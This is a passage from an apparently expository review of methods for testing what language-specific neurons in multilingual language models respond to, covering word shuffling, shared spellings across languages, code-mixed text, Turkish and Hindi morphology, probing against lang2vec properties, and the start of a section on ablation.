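The high values for Chinese, Japanese and Thai should also be treated with some caution, because these languages don't put spaces between words and Verma and colleagues don't say how they divided the sentences. A program that splits text at spaces would treat a whole Chinese clause as one word and leave it nearly intact. Korean and Russian do use spaces and were also stable, so the main result doesn't depend on these three languages.

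Activation probabilities and entropies barely changed either. But that comparison covers the distribution over all selected neurons, which can hide changes in individual ones. If one neuron's activation probability falls from 60 to 40 percent and another's rises from 40 to 60, the distribution stays the same.

The experiment makes it unlikely that most language-specific units depend on normal word order. It doesn't show what they depend on instead, because shuffled text keeps the script, tokens, whole words, word endings and topic. The selection methods may also have favoured this outcome, because few specific word orders are regular enough to meet SAE-LAPE's 98 percent requirement.

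### What shuffling can miss

A neuron that depends on word order may still fire on shuffled text by chance. Suppose it fires on *ne* only directly after a noun. The Hindi sentence has eight words, three of them nouns (*mukhyamantrī*, *Dillī* and *yojnāẽ*). Random shuffling puts *ne* directly after one of these nouns 37.5 percent of the time, so the neuron still fires in those versions. If it responds to several such patterns, it could well stay on the list.

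As with romanization, keeping the list of neurons fixed and comparing each neuron's activation on the same word before and after shuffling is better. Averaging over twenty random orders reduces the effect of chance. One can then separate the cases where *ne* follows a noun from those where it doesn't. Milder changes help show which aspects of word order a neuron depends on. Swapping neighbouring words disrupts short sequences, while moving whole phrases keeps the sequences within them intact and changes only the order of the phrases.

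A neuron might also stop firing just because shuffling makes the text strange. Hindi is a natural control because its word order is fairly free. *Dillī mẽ mukhyamantrī ne naī yojnāẽ śurū kī̃* puts "in Delhi" first but is still an ordinary sentence. A neuron that fires on this version and not on the shuffled one depends on grammatical order, or at least on familiar sequences, rather than on one fixed arrangement.

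None of this shows whether Hindi word order alone can activate a neuron. To test that, one can write English words in Hindi order, as in "Chief minister Delhi in new schemes launched." A neuron that responds to a verb at the end of a sentence should fire on "launched" here but not when the same words are in the usual English order.

### Words in languages that share an alphabet

French and Spanish use nearly the same letters, so script can explain little of a neuron's preference for one over the other. The test sentences should avoid letters that differ, such as *ñ* in Spanish and *ç* in French, or include versions without accents.

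A model's first layer can already contain enough information to separate languages as similar as Spanish and Portuguese. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) trained classifiers to recognise about 200 languages from the average of a sentence's vectors in each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. In layer 1, Spanish and Portuguese each scored 0.93, while Hindi scored 0.74 because the classifier confused it with other languages written in Devanagari. The first layer can do little to combine information across words, so the Spanish and Portuguese scores suggest that words, or typical sequences of letters, are enough to separate the two.

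To find out which words matter to a French neuron, one can exchange function words and content words separately. The French sentence *La clé de mon voisin est sous la chaise*, "My neighbour's key is under the chair", has a Spanish equivalent with the same word order, *La llave de mi vecino está bajo la silla*. A neuron that responded only to word order couldn't distinguish them. Two mixtures complete the set, and each hypothesis predicts which words will activate the neuron:

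| Sentence | French function words | French content words | French passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *La clé de mon voisin est sous la chaise* | *mon, est, sous* | *clé, voisin, chaise* | nearly all words |
| *La llave de mon vecino est sous la silla* | *mon, est, sous* | none | uncertain |
| *La clé de mi voisin está bajo la chaise* | none | *clé, voisin, chaise* | uncertain |
| *La llave de mi vecino está bajo la silla* | none | none | none |

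The table leaves *la* and *de* out of the function words because French and Spanish share them, but they can be used to test the effect of context. The activation at the first *la* must be the same in all four sentences because no other words come before it. If the neuron fires at the second *la* in French but not in Spanish, its activation depends on the preceding words.

Words with the same spelling and different meanings allow a finer test. *Son* is French for "his" or "her", as in *Elle a perdu son chapeau*, "She has lost her hat". It is also French for "sound", as in *Le son est faible*, "The sound is weak". In Spanish it means "they are", as in *Mis amigos son altos*, "My friends are tall". Three hypotheses about a French neuron then predict different results:

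| Word and sentence | The spelling *son* | The French possessive | A French passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *son* in *Elle a perdu son chapeau* | fires | fires | fires |
| *chapeau* in the same sentence | silent | silent | fires |
| *son* in *Le son est faible* | fires | silent | fires |
| *son* in *Mis amigos son altos* | fires | silent | silent |

English also has the word *son*, so a neuron that responded only to this spelling would fire in all three languages, and LAPE would be unlikely to select it for French. More generally, if a neuron fires far more often on French than on Spanish, shared spellings can't be its only cue, unless French uses them much more often.

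Testing a word outside a sentence shows what its form contributes. If a French neuron fires about as strongly on *chapeau* alone as it does in a French sentence, the word is enough, but if it fires only in the sentence, the earlier text matters. Models often produce unusual activations at the very start of a text, so it is safer to put the word after something neutral, such as a row of digits. For *son*, the result is ambiguous even if the neuron doesn't fire, because the word exists in both French and English and nothing else indicates which language is meant.

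Loanwords and names can show whether a neuron responds to a word's form or to the language of the text around it. Spanish uses *chalet* and *boutique* in their French spelling. A French neuron that fires on *chalet* in a Spanish sentence responds to the word's form, since a neuron that follows the language of the passage should not fire there. The same test works for names, by comparing a Spanish sentence about Jean Dupont from Lyon with the same sentence about Juan Pérez from Seville.

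A neuron that responds to a French name might also respond to France as a topic. Spanish sentences about French cheese or the French parliament, with no French words, would test this. The neuron's layer doesn't help distinguish language from culture, because *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* finds that culture-specific neurons tend to be in the upper layers, where language-specific neurons often are too.

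Related languages with partly different spellings can show whether shared tokens explain their shared neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues found 250 neurons common to Dutch and Afrikaans in Llama 3.1 8B. The two languages share many words, such as *water*, *hand* and *is*, and have many related words with different spellings, such as Dutch *mijn* and Afrikaans *my*. If the 250 neurons fire mainly on the identical words, the overlap reflects shared tokens, but if they fire just as much on pairs like *mijn* and *my*, shared spelling can't fully explain it.

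### Sentences that are correct in two languages

A sentence can be valid in two languages. *My hand is in warm water* means the same in English and Afrikaans. Spanish and Portuguese share many such sentences. Martins and Dunn collected 70 of them, mostly adapted from news reports. One is *Este documento será publicado esta semana*, "This document will be published this week". Native speakers of each language confirmed that the sentences were valid.

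Martins and Dunn ran each ambiguous sentence through Llama 3.2 1B by itself and after a short sentence in Portuguese, Spanish or French. They averaged the vectors over the ambiguous sentence only, so they compared identical tokens in different contexts. They measured how far this average moved relative to the typical positions of the three languages. French sentences moved it the most, followed by Portuguese and then Spanish ones. The movement was small in the first and last layers.

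The language of the earlier text therefore seems to affect how the model represents the same words, but part of the effect may come from content. In Martins and Dunn's example, the Spanish and French beginnings both mean "There is no way out", while the Portuguese one means "I informed him about this yesterday".

This difference also weakens their conclusion that the model treats ambiguous sentences as Spanish by default, which rests partly on the larger movement after Portuguese. Their count of which language each sentence was nearest to doesn't support it well either. In layer 8, 77 percent of the ambiguous sentences were nearest to the typical position of Portuguese. In layer 16, the last, 68 percent of the ambiguous sentences and 97 percent of the clearly Portuguese ones were nearest to French, though none of them could be French. The typical positions came from European Parliament debates,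 which differ from news sentences, and this may have distorted the distances.

Sentence averages can't show which neurons change, but the same material would work well for testing a single neuron. The test would record a Spanish neuron's activation at every token of *Este documento será publicado esta semana*, once after a Spanish sentence and once after its Portuguese translation. If the neuron responds to tokens or short sequences of them, its activation should be nearly the same both times. If it responds to the language of the passage, it should fire only after the Spanish sentence. A neuron in a late layer could also differ between the two because the model predicts a different next word, for example *próxima* in Spanish and *que vem* in Portuguese. Comparing positions where the predicted word is the same in both languages would reduce that problem.

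### Neurons for words and neurons for passages

A firing rate of 60 percent can come from a neuron that fires only on a large set of French words, or from one that switches on soon after a French passage begins and stays on to the end. LAPE can't distinguish the two because it doesn't take the order of the tokens into account.

Some neurons clearly respond to single tokens or short sequences. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Voita and colleagues that found such neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes one in layer 1 of Pythia 70M, a small model from the research group EleutherAI. In 16 of the 20 passages that activated it most strongly, it fired on the letters *he* in German words beginning with *Schönhe*, such as *Schönheit*, "beauty". It also fires on many unrelated sequences, including the English "prime factors",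 but someone who read only those passages would take it for a German neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons that follow the language of a whole text, in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They averaged each neuron's activation over a European Parliament text and tested whether the average could identify the language. As they point out, an average can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns or French verbs. They therefore recorded the activations of the neurons that best identified the language at every token, and compared their activations on the same token inside and outside French text.

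Their clearest example of the method comes from programming languages. A neuron in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model fires on the word "return" in Go programs, but not on the same word in other programming languages. As in the test with *son*, the token is the same in each language, so it alone can't explain the difference.

The French neuron fires on most tokens of French text, but in other languages it also fires on French names and other words closely associated with France. Gurnee and colleagues regard these activations as exceptions that fit the neuron's main role. They may be right, since a French name is some evidence that French text will follow. The neuron could equally respond to two cues, French text and France as a topic.

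*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studied a German neuron in layer 3 of Pythia 70M. With a suitable threshold, its activation distinguished German from English with an F1 of 0.97. A neuron that responded only to certain words would do much worse. If it fired on the 40 percent of German tokens that were function words, and never on English, its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.4, for an F1 of 0.57.

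Their experiment also bears on word order, although they didn't design it to test that. They looked for trigrams (sequences of three tokens) that the model predicts well in German but badly when the neuron's activation is fixed at its average for English. To check each trigram in isolation, they placed it after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent in German, which amounts to shuffled German. In the trained model, fixing the neuron more than doubled the prediction error on the trigrams they kept. If this holds when the trigrams follow the random tokens, as the procedure suggests, common German words can activate the neuron without German word order.

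The trigrams also show how the two kinds of neuron can work together. Later layers recognise the beginning of a German sequence and predict its continuation, but only if the German neuron is active. So a late neuron that appears to detect particular German tokens may ignore them in an English text, because its cue would be both the tokens and the language of the passage. Quirke and colleagues chose trigrams that depended strongly on the German neuron, so their results don't show how common this arrangement is. Each sequence also seems to involve several late neurons rather than a single dedicated one.

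Pythia 70M has only about 12,000 neurons, so a single neuron may carry information that a larger model spreads over many. Studies of larger models have mostly compared sets of neurons or averages over sentences, which don't show how one neuron's activation changes from token to token.

A language-specific neuron has to stay active in one language, such as French, and inactive in others. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) used a baseline that tested only the first condition, selecting all neurons with an activation above zero throughout every sentence of a language. This gave a large number of neurons, many of which were selected for several languages.

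Three simple measurements can distinguish it from a word detector:

- How long it keeps firing. If a neuron fires on 60 percent of tokens independently of one another, ten in a row occur by chance only 0.6 percent of the time. Frequent long runs therefore suggest that it follows the passage.
- How it reacts to a change of language. When a French paragraph gives way to a Spanish one, a word detector should stop at the first Spanish word, while a neuron for passages may take several words to fall silent.
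- Whether it treats the same word differently. On *la*, *de* and *entre* ("between" in both languages), a neuron for French passages should fire in French text only.

Long runs can also come from a neuron that responds to a single French word, because attention carries information about the word forward. In that case, deleting the word should end the run. If no single deletion makes a difference, the neuron probably combines evidence from many words. The next step is to find out which words count most by inserting French function words, content words or names into a Spanish text until the neuron switches on.

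### Text that mixes two languages

Bilingual people often mix languages in one sentence, and such text should show whether a neuron responds to individual words or to the passage. For *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) used a program to replace 25, 50 or 75 percent of the words in 998 French and Chinese sentences with English, Spanish, Italian, Japanese or Korean translations. Google Translate translated each word separately, so a word with several meanings always got the same translation. The researchers checked samples from four of the ten language pairs by hand and found that 5 to 9 percent of the words were wrong.

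They ran the text through a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese, Llama 3.1 8B, and Cohere's Aya-23-8B, which was trained on a balanced mix of many languages. For each kind of text, they kept the most active neurons that together accounted for 90 percent of all activations, removed those common to every kind, and compared the resulting sets by Jaccard similarity. The remaining neurons aren't language-specific in LAPE's sense, since many could fire on several languages.

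Mixtures based on French had more similar neurons than mixtures based on Chinese in all three models. The difference was significant in 28 of 32 layers in Aya, 31 in the Chinese model and 24 in Llama, but it averaged only 0.006, 0.005 and 0.004. In Aya's first layer it was 0.101. If the average weights all 32 layers equally, that layer accounts for about half of Aya's average, and the other layers average only 0.003. The first layer is closest to the tokens, so shared spellings are a natural explanation for its larger difference.

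Trinley and colleagues attribute the pattern to language relationships and similar spelling rather than to training data. The design can't establish this, because French is closer overall than Chinese to the partner languages in family, alphabet and vocabulary. French shares its alphabet with three of the five partner languages, and two of those, Spanish and Italian, are close relatives. Chinese shares some characters with Japanese but none with the others in ordinary modern text.

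A second measurement suggests the opposite. Trinley and colleagues used the method of Kojima and colleagues to rank Aya's neurons by how well they identified each mixture, then counted the neurons that different mixtures shared. Pairs of Chinese-based mixtures shared 332 neurons on average, while pairs of French-based mixtures shared only 138. The individual figures don't follow family or spelling either. The reported overlap was 8.9 percent for Spanish and French and 17.5 percent for English and French, although Spanish is more closely related to French. Korean and Chinese overlapped by 41.1 percent and Japanese and Chinese by 20.7 percent, although Japanese is the one that uses Chinese characters. In discussing their study's limitations, Trinley and colleagues say they found no clear pattern by language family or script. They also suspect that the second method found neurons for mixed text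 in general, because it compared mixed sentences with unmixed ones.

The researchers also conclude that the base language matters more than the language mixed into it. The data fit this conclusion better, since mixtures with different bases shared only 83 neurons on average. But two mixtures with the same base keep that language's word order and also have many words in common, at least when the program has replaced only a quarter of the original words. Shuffling the words within the mixed sentences would show whether word order contributes.

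Recording a fixed set of French neurons at every word would make better use of this material. Suppose a neuron fires on 60 percent of words in French text and 4 percent in Spanish. If it responds to individual words, its firing rate should fall steadily as Spanish words replace French ones, to 46 percent with a quarter replaced, 32 percent with half and 18 percent with three quarters. A neuron that responds to the language of the whole passage might stay near 60 percent at first, then drop sharply once Spanish words dominate.

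The most direct evidence is whether the neuron fires on the inserted words. In a sentence that is three-quarters French, a word detector should fire on the French words but not on the Spanish ones, while a neuron for French passages should fire on both about equally often. The remaining French words should include some that also exist in Spanish, such as *la* and *de*, so that the same tokens appear in both mainly French and mainly Spanish contexts.

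## Testing whether the cue is morphology or grammar

Shuffling a sentence changes the order of its words but leaves each word intact, including its ending. The high overlap that Verma and colleagues found after shuffling is therefore not evidence for or against a role for morphology, the way a language builds words from stems and endings. A test for a morphological cue has to change the endings and keep the rest of the text the same. This is difficult because an ending is often its own token, so changing it also changes the tokens.

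### Endings that are also tokens

Tokenizers build their vocabularies from frequent sequences, so a common ending that occurs after thousands of stems can become its own token. Turkish has many such endings and can attach several to one word. For example, *evlerimizde* ("in our houses") consists of *ev* ("house"), *-ler* (plural), *-imiz* ("our") and *-de* ("in"). If the tokenizer splits the word at these boundaries, a neuron that responds only to the token *ler* will look as if it recognises plurals. Splitting off endings also makes the neuron fire more often, which makes it more likely to be selected as language-specific.

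A string of letters at the end of a word and a grammatical category are different cues. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) class words ending in *-ed* as a lexical concept and gerunds as a morphological one. A neuron that responds to the past tense should fire on *went*, even though it lacks *-ed*, while a neuron that responds to the letters should fire on *hundred*, which is not a past tense.

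### A worked example from Turkish

The Turkish plural ending is *-ler* or *-lar*, depending on the last vowel of the stem. After a number, the noun normally takes no plural ending, so *üç ev*, "three houses", is literally "three house". This makes it possible to separate a token, an ending and a meaning. The splits in this table are assumed, and a real test would need to check them in the model's own tokenizer:

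| Text | Tokens | The token *ler* | The plural ending | More than one thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *evler*, "houses" | ev + ler | fires | fires | fires |
| *kiler*, "pantry" | ki + ler | fires | silent | silent |
| *kitaplar*, "books" | kitap + lar | silent | fires | fires |
| *yıllar*, "years" | yıllar | silent | fires | fires |
| *üç ev*, "three houses" | üç + ev | silent | silent | fires |

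A neuron that fires on the Turkish word *evler* ("houses") could be responding to the token *ler*, the plural ending, or the plural meaning, and passages containing only words like *evler* can't distinguish the three. A neuron that responds to the token would also fire on *kiler* ("pantry"), where *ler* is not an ending, but not on *kitaplar* ("books"), where the plural ending is *lar*. The phrase *üç ev* ("three houses") separates the ending from the meaning, because it is plural in meaning but has no plural ending. Verbs are also worth including, because in *geldiler* ("they came") the same ending marks a plural subject.

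The activation has to be measured at the word's last token, because at *ev* the model hasn't yet read the ending. If the neuron fires at *ev* but not at *ler*, it may be in a late layer and respond to the model's prediction of a plural ending.

As with Devanagari words, one can also split *evler* into single letters to check whether the neuron depends on the token *ler*. If the neuron stops firing, the token may be its cue, or the model may have failed to recognise the word because that split is rare in its training data.

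### Changing one inflection at a time

Pairs of sentences that differ in a single inflection also work in languages with fewer endings. In Hindi, "The chief minister launched a new scheme" ends in *naī yojnā śurū kī*, and the plural version ends in *naī yojnāẽ śurū kī̃*. The noun and the verb both change, so a difference in activation could come from either. Combining each form of the noun with each form of the verb gives four sentences, two of them ungrammatical. At the verb, a neuron that responds to the plural form *kī̃* should fire in both sentences that contain it, while a neuron that responds to agreement should fire in the two sentences where the noun and verb match.

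Some endings have more than one function. *Laṛke* means "boys" in *ye laṛke*, "these boys", but "boy" in *is laṛke ne*, "this boy" as subject, because Hindi nouns change form before *ne*. The word and its tokens are the same in both phrases, so if a neuron fires on *laṛke* only after *ye*, it must be responding to more than the ending. It could be responding to the plural or to *ye* itself, and testing other plural nouns without *ye* would show which. The test needs *ye* and *is* because the model processes text from left to right, so its activations at *laṛke* can't depend on whether *ne* follows.

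Negative activations are also relevant to this test. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues describes a neuron in a translation model that had positive activations on present-tense verbs and negative ones on past-tense verbs.

Invented stems remove the influence of familiar words. *Mefip* and *dofun* mean nothing in Turkish, but their plurals would be *mefipler* and *dofunlar*. If a neuron fires on both plurals but not on the bare stems, its response doesn't depend on having learned particular plural nouns. Adding letters that aren't a Turkish ending, as in *mefipner*, tests whether any extra token has the same effect. The incorrect plural *mefiplar* tests whether the neuron fires only when the ending's vowel matches the stem. These words need to appear in ordinary Turkish sentences, because the neuron may not fire if nothing else identifies the language.

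The opposite test keeps real stems and removes their endings. It works reasonably well in Turkish, where a stem such as *ev*, "house", is itself a word. Finnish is harder because stems often change before an ending. *Kukat*, "flowers", is the plural of *kukka*, but removing the final *-t* leaves *kuka*, which means "who". Removing every ending from a passage also makes it strange, so a useful control removes the same number of letters from the beginnings of words.

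Finally, one can test whether a neuron responds to the same grammatical category in different forms. The German plurals *Tage* ("days"), *Kinder* ("children") and *Autos* ("cars") have different endings, while *Mütter* ("mothers") changes a vowel and adds no ending. A neuron for the German plural should fire on all four. To compare languages, one can use "in the house", which is *evde* in Turkish, with an ending, and *ghar mẽ* in Hindi, with a separate word after the noun. A neuron that responds to location itself should fire on both and on the English phrase, so it would hardly be specific to Turkish.

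### Which of these tests exist

No study seems to have tested how language-specific neurons respond to invented stems, removed endings or alternative token splits. Studies use sentence pairs much more often, but mostly to find grammar neurons rather than to test neurons already identified as language-specific.

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) examines feed-forward neurons in models trained on two languages. It uses BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other is not. For each neuron, it calculates a t-statistic. This is the difference between the neuron's average activations on acceptable and unacceptable sentences, divided by the uncertainty of that difference. The 5 percent of neurons in each module with the highest t-statistics count as grammar neurons. Because this share is fixed in advance, some of them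 may respond only weakly, so new sentence pairs are needed to confirm them.

This selection would also miss many neurons that respond to endings. A neuron that fires on the plural *-s* of *dogs* fires equally in "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". Comparing acceptable with unacceptable sentences finds neurons sensitive to whether the forms fit together. To find neurons sensitive to the forms themselves, researchers can compare *dog* with *dogs*. If a Hindi neuron is described as responding to verb endings, they should therefore start by comparing different forms of the same verb.

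In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven models for the units most responsive to each of 67 English grammatical phenomena. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject–verb and determiner–noun, involved overlapping sets of units, and the same was true in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar structures shared more units for subject–verb agreement.

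The units in that study are elements of the output of whole transformer blocks, not feed-forward neurons, so the result doesn't transfer directly to lists of neurons made with LAPE. It does suggest a grammatical reason why related languages might share language-specific neurons, though shared spelling could also explain the overlap. Changing inflections in Swedish and Danish sentences and recording the activations of the neurons that the two languages share would help decide between these explanations.

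### Case and gender in a Persian model

LAPE can also compare grammatical categories instead of languages. In *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati used it this way on ParsBERT, the Persian model in which LAPE found many "Japanese-specific" neurons. They wanted to know whether Persian's long history of borrowing had left traces in the model that help it represent languages Persian has been in contact with.

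They used translations of the same 1,000 news and Wikipedia sentences in eight languages, with every word labelled for part of speech and, where it applies, case and gender. Case marks a noun's role, such as subject or object. Persian has no grammatical gender and almost no case marking. At each of ParsBERT's 12 layers, Basirat and colleagues took the vector of 768 numbers for each token and measured how much a classifier could learn from it about a label:

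$$\hat{I} = \frac{I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $X$ is the vector and $Y$ is the label. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label without the vector, and $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the classifier can remove by using the vector. The score is 1 if the classifier can remove all of the uncertainty and 0 if it can remove none.

For parts of speech, the scores hardly changed with depth. English had the highest, followed by French, German and Arabic, while Hindi and Japanese had much lower ones. The order doesn't follow the amount of contact with Persian. The results for case and gender are more surprising:

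| Language | Case marking | Score for case | Genders | Score for gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | pronouns only | 0.9–1.0 in upper layers | pronouns only | high |
| French | pronouns only | 0.9–1.0 in upper layers | 2 | moderate |
| Japanese | particles | 0.9–1.0 in upper layers | none | high |
| Turkish | 6 or more cases | near 0 | none | high |
| German | 4 cases | near 0 | 3 | none recoverable |
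| Russian | 6 cases | near 0 | 3 | none recoverable |
| Arabic | 3 cases | 0.02, rising to about 0.2 | 2 | moderate |
| Hindi | postpositions | low | 2 | moderate |

The model scores high on gender in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, and close to zero on case, which Turkish marks with endings. Basirat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on Persian has learned to represent roles through word order and sentence structure, which helps with English but not with Turkish endings. They think the high gender score arises because the model picks up cues that gender is absent.

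A simpler explanation is that a label that never changes is easy to predict. Suppose the researchers calculated $H(Y)$ over all eight languages together, and 60 percent of tokens have no gender, 20 percent are masculine, 15 percent feminine and 5 percent neuter. The uncertainty is then 1.06 nats. A classifier that recognises Japanese and gives "no gender" a probability of 99 percent reduces this to 0.01 nats, so it scores 0.99 without detecting gender. If they calculated $H(Y)$ for Japanese alone, it would be zero and the score would be meaningless. Neither calculation supports the claim that the model represents Japanese gender.

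When applied to the same vectors, LAPE identified more elements selective for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs than for pronouns and adpositions (words such as "in" and Hindi *mẽ*). Neuter accounted for most of the gender-selective elements, and the instrumental, which marks the means of an action, accounted for most of the case-selective ones. Basirat and colleagues interpret a high count as a sign that many elements together represent a category, and point out that a low count doesn't mean the model can't represent it.

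These counts may depend on language more than grammar. Of the eight languages, only English, German and Russian have a neuter, and the instrumental occurs mainly in Russian and Turkish. An element that responds to Cyrillic letters could therefore appear selective for either category. The instrumental is also fairly rare, so estimates of its activation probability are less reliable, and some elements will have low entropy by chance. Running LAPE on the cases of one language at a time, with equal numbers of tokens for each case, would remove both problems.

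ParsBERT would be a poor model for studying endings in other languages. Its tokenizer was trained on Persian script and may break up or fail to recognise text in other scripts, so a Russian or Turkish ending can be lost before it reaches the first layer. The near-zero scores for case could come from this rather than from Persian grammar. Azerbaijani would be a useful comparison because it is closely related to Turkish, but its speakers in Iran write it in the Arabic script.

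ParsBERT is also an encoder, which reads the whole sentence at once, so it could use a following *ne* to interpret *laṛke*. A model that reads from left to right can't do this. The 768 elements belong to the vectors that pass between layers, so they are not feed-forward neurons like those Tang and colleagues selected.

### Grammar that languages share

A neuron that responded to plurals in general would fire in every language that has them, so LAPE would not identify it as language-specific. The more grammar a model represents in a form shared across languages, the less is left for language-specific neurons. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) investigates this sharing in Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, trained on a more balanced mixture of languages.

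The researchers took sentences in 23 languages, labeled for categories such as number, gender and tense. For each category in each language, they trained a classifier on vectors from layer 16, the middle of the network. They also trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same layer. They then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to each classifier's decision, and kept the 32 most influential features for each classifier.

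For the same category, two languages shared up to about 21 of their 32 features (a Jaccard similarity of 0.5). One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. Both models gave similar results, so a balanced training mixture doesn't seem to be necessary for this sharing.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages and ran the classifiers again. Performance in Llama 3 fell to 61 percent, close to chance. It fell almost as far, to 64 percent, when they removed only the most widely shared quarter of these features. The classifiers therefore depended mostly on a small group of features common to many languages.

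Some of the overlap is not specific to a single grammatical category. The feature sets for different categories, such as past tense and plural, overlapped by 13.9 percent on average, and those for singular and masculine by 40.6 percent. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the higher figure to words that mark both, such as the French pronoun *il* ("he"). Sentence length could also contribute. The classifiers used the sum of the vectors over all tokens, which tends to grow with length, and longer sentences are more likely to contain a plural or a past tense. Repeating the analysis with sentences of equal length would show how much length contributes.

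Two other results make it unlikely that length explains all of it. Some of the features the researchers inspected were active on plural nouns or past-tense verbs in several languages. Raising or lowering a single feature while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish also often changed the number or tense of the translation, and rarely affected other grammatical categories. Some of these interventions required activations far above any in normal text, and some produced nonsense.

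If Turkish and French plurals activate the same feature, a Turkish-specific unit is more likely to respond to how Turkish marks the plural than to plurality itself. Early in the network, the model has to recognise *-ler* and *-lar* before it can activate a common plural feature, and near the end it has to turn "plural" back into the right ending. In Arora and colleagues' work, the automatic descriptions of some Arabic neurons in the last layer mention prefixes, which would fit this second role.

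Language-specific units could still represent grammar in two cases. The first is when few languages have the grammatical category. Turkish has a past tense for events the speaker knows about only indirectly, so *gelmiş* means roughly "apparently he came". Even an abstract unit for this category would appear specific to Turkish if no other language in the comparison set had it. Bulgarian also marks reported events, so it would be a good language to add. The second case is gender, which languages assign differently. "Table" is masculine in German and feminine in French, so a model has to learn each noun's gender separately in each language, even if it represents "masculine" the same way in both.

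Layer 16 may also be where languages share the most, since most language-specific neurons in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B are in later layers. The SAE was also trained on mostly English text, so it had few examples from which to learn features for endings that English lacks. An SAE trained on a later layer with text in several languages could well find more grammatical features specific to one language.

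### Comparing neurons with a database of language properties

Instead of changing the text, one can ask whether a neuron's activation follows a grammatical property across languages. Verma and colleagues did this with lang2vec, a database that describes each language by its family, syntax and phonology, or sound system. They averaged each unit's activation over text in each language, then tried to predict one property from that one number:

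$$y_f^{(k)} = \beta_{n,f}\, x_n^{(k)} + \epsilon^{(k)}$$

Here $x_n^{(k)}$ is the average activation of unit $n$ on language $k$, and $y_f^{(k)}$ is property $f$ of that language, such as whether the verb comes last. The slope $\beta_{n,f}$ comes from ridge regression, which penalises steep slopes to stabilise estimates from few data points. They fitted the slope on four fifths of the languages and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each language had been in the test set. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for.

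The units that stayed on the list after romanization had the highest scores for all three groups of properties, in both Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Verma and colleagues conclude that the units that don't depend on script are the ones that represent deeper linguistic structure. Staying on the list after shuffling wasn't associated with higher scores, and in the SAEs, units selected both before and after shuffling had lower scores than those selected only once. Language family could be predicted from Llama's SAE features in early layers, but phonology only in the deepest ones.

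The small number of languages limits what these scores can show. If the probing used the eleven languages of the romanization experiment, each test rested on only two or three. Six of the eleven (Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Japanese and Korean) put the verb last. There are 462 ways to choose six languages out of eleven, so a neuron with random activations has a 2 in 462 chance of activating most strongly or most weakly on exactly those six. Among 1,000 such neurons, about four would separate the verb-final languages from the other five by chance.

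Verma and colleagues summarise each group of properties by its maximum scores, which makes chance matches more likely to affect the results. A group with more properties also has more chances of a high maximum, so the scores for family, syntax and phonology aren't directly comparable. Repeating the procedure with the properties randomly reassigned among the languages would show how high the maximum can get by chance. Sajjad and colleagues recommend similar control tasks for classifiers, to check that a good result reflects what the model represents.

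Chance doesn't easily explain why the units kept after romanization score higher, because it raises the scores of all the groups. But the kept units may still depend on script. Romanization barely changes English and Spanish text, so units for these two languages are more likely to be kept than units for Hindi or Japanese, whatever cue they respond to. A unit that responds to English and Spanish could predict many properties that European languages share. Restricting the comparison to units for the nine languages in other scripts would test whether this explains the higher scores.

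Script is also closely tied to the properties. Of the eleven languages, only Russian and Bulgarian use Cyrillic, and they are also the only Slavic ones, so a neuron that responds to Cyrillic letters perfectly predicts whether a language is Slavic. None of the six verb-final languages uses Latin or Cyrillic letters. Language family could therefore appear early simply because early layers distinguish scripts.

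Phonology may appear late because the penalty in ridge regression affects units with small activations more. With the penalty of 1 that Verma and colleagues used, a unit that follows a property perfectly gets an $R^2$ of 0.99 on the fitted languages if its squared deviations from its average add up to 10, but only 0.17 if they add up to 0.1. Activations tend to grow with depth, so deeper layers would have an advantage unless the researchers rescaled the activations first. For this explanation to hold, the family signal would have to be strong enough to show up despite the penalty.

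Even a reliable correlation would not identify the cue, because it rests on averages over whole languages. The Turkic languages would be good material for a more direct test. Turkish uses Latin letters, Kazakh mostly Cyrillic and Uyghur the Arabic script, but all three normally put the verb last and form plurals with related endings. A neuron that fires on those endings in all three scripts, but not on the same letters in words like Turkish *kiler* ("pantry"), where they are part of the stem, would be much better evidence that the cue is morphology than a high $R^2$.

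## Testing what the neurons do to the model's output

The tests so far change the text and record how a neuron responds. Ablation and steering instead change the neuron's activation and measure the effect on what the model writes or how well it predicts a given text. A large effect shows that the model uses the neuron, but not what activates it.

Suppose three neurons have the same output weights, which raise the scores of Devanagari tokens, but one fires on Devanagari letters, one on Hindi function words and one on Indian politics. In a Hindi news report, all three are active most of the time, so switching off any one of them lowers those scores by about the same amount and causes the same mistakes, even though their cues differ. Conversely, two neurons that fire on the same letters can have unrelated output weights, so switching off one may harm the output while switching off the other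 has no visible effect.

### Zeroing, replacing and adding

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero at every token, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. If the model then predicts Hindi worse, it was using the neuron on Hindi text.

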